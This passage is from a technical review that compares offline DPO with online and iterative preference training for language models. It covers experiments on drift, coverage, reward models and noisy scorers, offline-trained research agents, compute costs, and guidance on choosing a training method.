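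GRPO was almost insensitive to β here, while DPO was extremely sensitive. Stylianou and colleagues argue that a low β lets the DPO model drift into malformed text that appears in none of its training pairs, whereas GRPO samples such text and receives a penalty for it. With DPO, the smaller model's share of valid output rises steadily with β, which fits this account. But the larger model's share fell from 69% at β = 0.5 to 10% at β = 1.

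Drift cannot explain the results at β = 0 either. The DPO loss is then always log 2, so its gradient is zero and training should leave the model unchanged. Perhaps the untrained models already failed to produce the right format with the short instructions used in training. The paper reports 54% and 100% valid output for the two untrained models, but with much longer instructions that listed suggested settings. If they produced no valid output with the short instructions, the DPO runs failed to learn the format rather than forgetting it.

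A model that has drifted too far needs a lower learning rate or fewer steps, while one that has not learned the format needs more training. Testing the untrained models with the short instructions and measuring drift would show which explanation is right. Both are possible given the training budgets, because GRPO ran for about six hours on one GPU with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and DPO ran for about one hour with half that rate and a much smaller batch.

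With only two samples per request, the smaller GRPO model produced valid output 81% of the time. The sweep has one run per setting, so the odd result for the larger DPO model at β = 1 could come from a single bad run.

Stylianou and colleagues repeated one configuration of a hybrid method, which trains with GRPO and then with DPO at β = 1. Four seeds scored between 0.56 and 0.60, all with fully valid output. This was the best of ten hybrid configurations, and in six of the ten the DPO stage lowered quality. A developer can therefore conclude that one good configuration is repeatable, but can learn little from these seeds about how hard it is to find. The task is also unusually simple, since the output is two numbers and the penalty for bad format is explicit, whereas a long answer can go wrong in many ways that no reward function detects.

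### Research agents trained without online reinforcement learning

Online training is most expensive for agents that search the web, because every practice attempt involves many searches. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that such agents do not need online training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions, then had the model attempt each task several times. A language model scored the attempts, and the researchers trained the agent with DPO on 21,000 pairs, each containing a better and a worse attempt.

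The finished OffSeeker agent scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese. WebSailor-32B, which is four times its size and was trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5%. The closest competitor of similar size was WebExplorer-8B, also trained online. Each 8B agent scored higher than the other on three of the six benchmarks. WebExplorer led on both versions of BrowseComp, and OffSeeker led on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

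These agents differ in much more than their final stage of training. OffSeeker had 33,000 sessions for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), compared with 13,000 for WebExplorer and 858 for DeepDive-9B, another agent in the comparison. How much each agent improved after SFT is therefore more informative. The table uses scores that Zhou and colleagues collected from published reports and their own tests. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

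| System | Training after SFT | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | Offline DPO | 47.6 to 51.5 | 24.2 to 26.6 | 10.6 to 12.8 | 11.7 to 13.8 |
| DeepDive-9B | Online | – | 15.7 to 15.1 | 5.6 to 6.3 | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Online | 66.0 to 74.1 | 28.3 to 44.1 | 24.4 to 35.3 | 23.9 to 30.6 |

Online training barely changed DeepDive's scores on the two search benchmarks but added 7 to 16 points for WebSailor-v2, several times what DPO added for OffSeeker. The models differ in size and data, so this does not prove that online training would have improved OffSeeker by as much. But it does show that a strong agent can still improve a lot after SFT, which weakens the claim that online reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The evidence supports the narrower claim that good supervised data can make a small offline agent competitive with many agents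 trained online.

The size of DPO's own contribution is also uncertain. The text-only version of GAIA has 103 questions, so the gain of 3.9 points is four more right answers. In a separate test of context length, what seems to be the same model scored 56.3% on GAIA, almost five points above its main result. DPO improved the score on all six benchmarks, and on both benchmarks used to test the 4B and 14B versions, so the direction of its effect is more certain than the size.

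Zhou and colleagues trained an 8B model with GRPO for 50 steps after SFT. This could have provided a matched comparison with offline training, but they used the run mainly to estimate costs. The searches cost about $350, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Their cost table lists the offline method at $0, which leaves out the searches used to create its data. At about 11 tool calls per session, the 33,000 sessions alone involved roughly 370,000 calls. At the quoted price of $1 per thousand searches, those calls could have cost about as much as the GRPO run's searches, although other researchers can reuse the data for free.

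### The experiments side by side

Only Tang and colleagues plotted quality against measured drift, and only Stylianou and colleagues reported results from several training seeds, which they did for one hybrid configuration. The evidence that online training improves final quality is therefore much stronger than the evidence on which method is more stable.

| Study | Task | Methods | What was matched | Result | Main weakness |
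|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Summaries and dialogue | Online and offline IPO | Loss, labelled pairs, drift | Online better at equal drift on four datasets | Small models; compute not matched |
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue, safety, programming | PPO, DPO, iterative DPO | Starting models in most tests | PPO usually best; DPO collapsed on CodeContest | PPO tuned far more; safety data differed |
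| Ivison and colleagues | 11 general benchmarks | PPO and DPO | Starting model, labelled pairs, roughly the tuning | PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average | One run per setting; drift not measured |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Maths and open-ended chat | Offline, semi-online and online DPO; GRPO | Starting model, prompts, reward signal | Online and semi-online well ahead of offline | Far more feedback for the online chat runs; drift not reported |
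| Stylianou and colleagues | Audio settings | GRPO and DPO at four values of β | Starting models, source of reward | GRPO at least 94% valid; DPO between 0% and 98% | Unexplained result at β = 0; unequal compute |
| Zhou and colleagues | Web research | Offline DPO against published online agents | Benchmarks only | Offline 8B agent competitive with some larger online ones | No matched online run |

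## Why fresh samples help and when to pay for them

Online training seems to help because the training pairs stay close to what the model currently writes, and because a separate reward model learns more from the preference labels than DPO does. Generating new pairs and training a reward model both take computation, and a poor reward model can make the results worse instead of better.

The advantage is puzzling because most online runs use no extra human judgements. The reward model learns from the same pairs as offline DPO, so its scores on new responses cannot add information about people's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods produce the same model if the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions and training optimises both exactly. The advantage must therefore come from ways that real models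 fail to meet these conditions.

### Replaying an online run offline

Tang and colleagues, who found online IPO better than offline IPO at equal drift, ran further experiments to find out why. One possible cause was coverage, since an online run includes many more responses than a fixed dataset. They saved every batch from an online run, 32 labelled pairs at each of 4,000 steps, and used them as offline data. Training on the batches in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the model gets the same prompts, responses and labels, but most of the responses come from earlier or later versions of itself.

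On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled data worked little better than training on the original offline data, so wider coverage alone cannot explain the gap on those datasets. On Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled data came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the good results of semi-online training.

How much order matters also depends on the loss and the model size. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online data. With larger models, shuffled data also closed much of the gap with online data on two of three tasks. Their largest model had 11 billion parameters, so order may matter less for today's much larger models.

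Another possible explanation was the quality of the recorded responses. Tang and colleagues used the final model from an online run to write both responses in every pair, labelled the pairs with their simulated judge, and trained offline from the SFT model. The result was only slightly better than the SFT model, even though a far better model had written the data. Pairing responses from an early online checkpoint with responses from the final one, which gives a clearer difference in quality, did not help either.

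Taking at least one response in each pair from the SFT model did help. Such pairs compare responses that the model might write at the start of training. The original dataset had the same property, because the SFT model had learned to imitate the responses in it.

The researchers also found that offline models ranked 60–70% of the recorded pairs correctly and online models slightly under half, yet the online models wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. Making an offline model better at ranking recorded pairs is therefore unlikely to close the gap in response quality.

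A separate judge may still help. The preference model that labelled the online samples ranked 70–90% of its training pairs correctly and was generally more accurate than the policies on fresh samples. It had the advantage of reading both responses together, whereas a policy assigns each response a probability separately.

### Coverage and control of drift

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason why offline training needs broader data. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between a model's probability for a response and the probability of that response in the data:

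$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Here μ is the distribution that produced the recorded responses, and they assume it is the reference model. They prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO can guarantee a good result only if this bound holds for every possible model π. Online RLHF needs the bound to hold only for models that have drifted a limited amount from the reference, because its KL penalty acts on fresh samples and keeps the model within that limit. DPO doesn't limit drift this way, so it can move probability to responses outside the data.

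For language models, the stronger condition holds only with a C too large to give a useful guarantee. There are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the reference model gives at least one of them a probability of 10^−500 or less. A model that always wrote that response would make C at least 10^500.

The weaker condition is not necessarily reassuring either. Even when a policy has drifted only 1 nat from the reference model, one in ten of its answers can be ones that the reference model is 22,000 times less likely to write. Song and colleagues therefore assume that the ratio between the two models' probabilities stays reasonably small within the permitted drift. If it does not, the reward model may be badly wrong about responses that the policy writes often.

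Their method HyPO tests the role of drift control. It applies the DPO loss to recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current model, so it needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate and less drift than DPO, and it also did better on general chat benchmarks. But Swamy and colleagues note that adding this penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap with online methods, so poor control of drift is probably one of several causes of that gap.

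*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves, for an idealised update, that DPO does not directly increase the probability of a good response that appears in no pair. Such a response can become more likely only through its similarity to other responses. Sampling from an improving model can add these missing responses to the data.

### Judging is often easier than writing

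Swamy and colleagues argue that online training has the advantage on problems where recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. To isolate the effect of fresh samples, they trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries online and offline, using the DPO loss for both and keeping the starting model, preference data, settings and number of training steps the same. In the online runs, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the researchers paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

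Online DPO had a higher win rate across three seeds, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO on the same human labels. The reward model had evidently learned something from those labels that the policy had not learned through offline DPO.

In a maze, for example, a judge that checks whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall can be learned from a modest variety of good and bad routes, while a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a language reward model scores a finished response, while a DPO model has to represent the value of every possible next token, which depends on what the reference model would write afterwards. If the rule for judging is simple, it can be learned more reliably than the policy from the same preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among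 policies that are best under some simple rule.

Several results support this account. Reward models fitted held-out pairs better than DPO models of the same size, and they picked better summaries from a set of samples. A reward model much smaller than the policy did this almost as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online DPO barely changed the win rate, so having more samples does not seem to be the main benefit.

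However, one of their experiments also suggests that matching the data to the model matters. When the SFT model had written the recorded pairs and GPT-4o had labelled them, offline DPO did about as well as online DPO from the same SFT model. The comparison is not clean, because GPT-4o now supplied the labels and also judged the results. A further online round starting from the DPO model still helped, perhaps because that model no longer wrote like the SFT model that had produced the pairs.

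If this account is right, online training should help little when writing a good answer is as easy as recognising one, as might be the case for tasks with one-word answers. It should also help little when the rule for judging answers is itself complicated, because learning a reward model is then no easier than learning to write good answers.

### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

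In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They find that the better method depends on which model is too limited to represent what it should learn, and they produce opposite results using the same small problem.

Suppose a prompt has two good responses, A and B, each with a reward of 1, and a bad response, C, with a reward of 0. The reference model gives all three equal probability, and the policy is limited so that C's log-probability is always halfway between those of A and B. The policy can then avoid C only by favouring one good response and making the other unlikely.

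RLHF with an accurate reward model learns to write A every time, because that earns the full reward. DPO is trained to fit every comparison. Raising A's probability improves the fit to "A beats C" but worsens the fit to "B beats C" by more, so the loss is lowest when all three responses are equally likely.

Now suppose the policy can represent any set of probabilities, but the reward model always scores C halfway between A and B. The reward model's best fit gives all three the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy the same as the reference model. DPO uses no separate reward model and learns to write A and B equally often. The table gives the results for β = 0.1.

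| What is limited | Method | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | RLHF | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Policy | DPO | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reward model | RLHF | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reward model | DPO | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with GPT-2-large. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and supplied the true scorer, while DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last layers of the reward model. The DPO runs were online, so these experiments test the value of a separate reward model and provide little evidence about fresh samples.

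In their theory, fresh samples cannot always repair a limited policy, but online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RLHF when the policy and reward model share the same limits. Online DPO concentrates the model's limited capacity on the responses the model currently writes, whereas a reward model fitted beforehand is trained before those responses are known.

A reward model can also have an advantage over DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error is at most of the order of √(k log d/n), apart from minor factors, while DPO's is at least of the order of d/n. With 100,000 pairs and 10,000 features, 10 of which affect the reward, these bounds are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. With 10 million pairs they are about 0.003 and 0.001, so the theorem no longer shows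 an advantage for the reward model. In a GPT-2-large experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models ranked responses better than DPO models as data became scarce.

### A separate reward model without fresh samples

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, credit much of the gain from iterative training to the separate preference model, whereas Tang and colleagues credit sampling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's results make it possible to estimate the two effects separately.

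The experiments used Pythia-2.8B and single-turn dialogues from HH-RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter reward model relabelled the preference pairs and later evaluated the results. The separate preference model started from the same SFT model as the policy and was trained on the same relabelled pairs.

Zhang and colleagues propose DP3O, which uses this preference model without sampling. It trains on the recorded pairs but softens their labels. If the preference model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of winning, and the method weights this estimate and the recorded label equally, the target becomes 80%. At the paper's β of 0.05, the optimal margin is then about 28 nats instead of infinite. The finite margin can't explain all of the benefit, because two methods that softened every label by the same fixed amount did worse than DPO.

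The table shows average win rates against the SFT model's responses and the chosen responses in the data.

| Source of the preference signal | Recorded responses | Fresh responses over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Separate preference model | 68.0% | 72.7% |

In the top right cell, the policy's own implicit reward ranked the fresh samples. Fresh samples added 3.5 points without a separate preference model, and the preference model added 4.7 points without fresh samples. Using both added 9.4 points, or 11.0 when the iterative method also used soft labels. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because each improvement still helps when the other is already in use.

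The sizes of these effects are less certain. All methods shared one learning rate and one β, which may have suited some better than others, and the paper reports no repeated training runs for this comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but it scored 4.7 points lower in this test.

A test with random labels suggests why a separate reward model helps. Zhang and colleagues chose the winner in each training pair at random and trained Pythia-1.4B for three epochs. DPO fitted these labels almost perfectly and became worse at predicting real preferences. The reward model stayed near chance on both the random labels and real preferences. Its whole network was trainable, so it could probably have memorised the labels with different training, but under these settings it was much less prone to fit noise.

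### The iterative DPO loop

Iterative DPO combines both benefits with the ordinary DPO loss. Before it starts, the developer needs a reward model, a checking program or another judge. Each round then has five steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues used 8.
2. The scorer rates every response.
3. The trainer pairs the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one and drops prompts whose responses all have the same score.
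4. The trainer applies the DPO loss to these pairs.
5. The developer keeps the original reference model or replaces it with the newly trained one.

Keeping the original reference makes β easier to interpret, because the margin has the same starting point in every round. Resetting it, as in TR-DPO, gives the model more room to improve but weakens the constraint. The algorithm in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* resets the reference each round. Either way, developers should measure drift from the original SFT model, since drift from the latest reference can look small in every round while the total grows.

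Training on fresh samples may not beat offline DPO in the early rounds. Zhang and colleagues used a third of the prompts in each round, and the average win rate was 41% after one round, 62% after two and 73% after three. Offline DPO on all the prompts scored 63%, so a developer who stopped after two rounds would have seen no benefit from sampling. The win rate was still rising at the end, and the experiment does not show when further rounds would start to do harm.

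### How a bad scorer undoes the gain

Zhang and colleagues also reversed a share of the training labels at random, which made the preference model less accurate. The table shows average win rates after training on these labels.

| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

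With 30% of labels reversed, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO but fell behind DP3O. With 45% reversed, it got worse in every round and finished with a 17% win rate against the SFT model. Random scoring should have left the model roughly where it started, so the collapse suggests that the scorer's errors had a consistent direction, such as a bias toward some bad style. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses would select for that style, and the next round would produce more of it.

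A developer can test for this before training. The SFT model writes two responses to each of 300 prompts, and people or a trusted judge choose the better one. If the scorer agrees with 70% of the choices, the standard error of that rate is about 2.6 percentage points. The developer should repeat the test with new samples after each round, because Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the recorded data.

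Using the policy as its own scorer avoids training another model but is riskier. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, policies ranked pairs of their own samples no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues gained 3.5 points with the self-scoring version of iterative DPO, so the method can work, but a developer should check it on fresh pairs first.

A small scorer can still be useful if the trainer gives less weight to its uncertain labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on a minority of the human labels and had them label the remaining pairs. Training larger models on the most confident 30% of these labels gave better results, on average, than training on human labels for all the remaining pairs.

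Afzali and colleagues' full method keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by the scorer's confidence. A gap of 0.2 between a pair's two scores gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76. They tested this on recorded pairs, with one run per setting and a reward model as the judge. A scorer may be confident and wrong on fresh samples, so confidence weighting does not replace the test against trusted judgements.

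### What fresh samples cost

On four GPUs, offline DPO took Zhang and colleagues 0.92 hours, DP3O took 1.55 hours, and iterative DPO took 2.67 hours, 2.9 times as long as offline DPO.

The ratio changes when a developer tunes the settings, because recorded pairs can be reused. For a developer with an 8-billion-parameter model and 60,000 prompts, one DPO run would take 24 GPU-hours, scaled down from the training times that Mahadik and colleagues report. The other figures are assumptions: training a reward model takes 20 GPU-hours, each prompt gets eight responses of 500 tokens, and writing runs at 5,000 tokens a second and scoring at 20,000.

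| GPU-hours | Existing pairs | Pairs sampled once from the SFT model | Iterative DPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the reward model | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Write and score 480,000 responses | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| DPO training | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| First run | 24 | 61 | 61 |
| Each further run | 24 | 24 | 41 |
| Full runs within 300 GPU-hours | 12 | 10 | 6 |

Sampling once from the SFT model takes as much compute as the iterative method in the first run, but runs at every other setting can reuse the pairs. The pairs are close to the model's own writing at the start, but become less so as it trains. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, offline DPO on such pairs improved the model but performed much worse than semi-online DPO.

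The iterative method allows half as many tuning runs as training on existing pairs. Poor settings can more than erase the gain from DPO, so twelve offline runs might produce a better model than one or two untuned iterative runs. If a program can check the answers, the developer avoids paying for the reward model and most of the scoring. Human labels or calls to a commercial judge would add to the cost. Fully online training can also spend far more of its time generating responses, as in the PPO run by Ivison and colleagues.

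### Choosing a method

Open training recipes often combine offline and online training. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 apply DPO to prepared preference pairs, then use online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 tested both offline and online DPO. The recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models include online reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Olmo 3's preference pairs came from two outside models, one large and one very small. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues, who found little benefit unless one response in the pair came from the SFT model. Their main experiments used models with 770 million parameters, so their finding is a reason to test pairs from outside models rather than reject them.

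The table suggests a starting point for common situations. "Reliable" means that the scorer agrees well with trusted judgements on the current model's responses.

| Scorer | Match between recorded data and model | Task and budget | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks answers | Any | Maths or code, with money for several runs | Online or semi-online training |
| Program that checks answers | Poor | Maths or code, with money for one or two runs | Sample once from the SFT model, check the answers and run DPO |
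| Reliable reward model | Poor | Open-ended chat, with money for several runs | Iterative DPO, with a new test of the scorer each round |
| Reliable reward model | Good | Open-ended chat on a small budget | DPO on recorded pairs, with soft labels from the reward model |
| Reliable but expensive judge | Poor | Open-ended chat on a small budget | Sample once from the SFT model, buy labels and run DPO |
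| Reliable scorer of whole sessions | Few recorded sessions | Agents with expensive tool calls | SFT on successful sessions, then DPO on the agent's own attempts |
| Poor or untested scorer | Any | Any | DPO on trusted labels, with spare money going to more labels |
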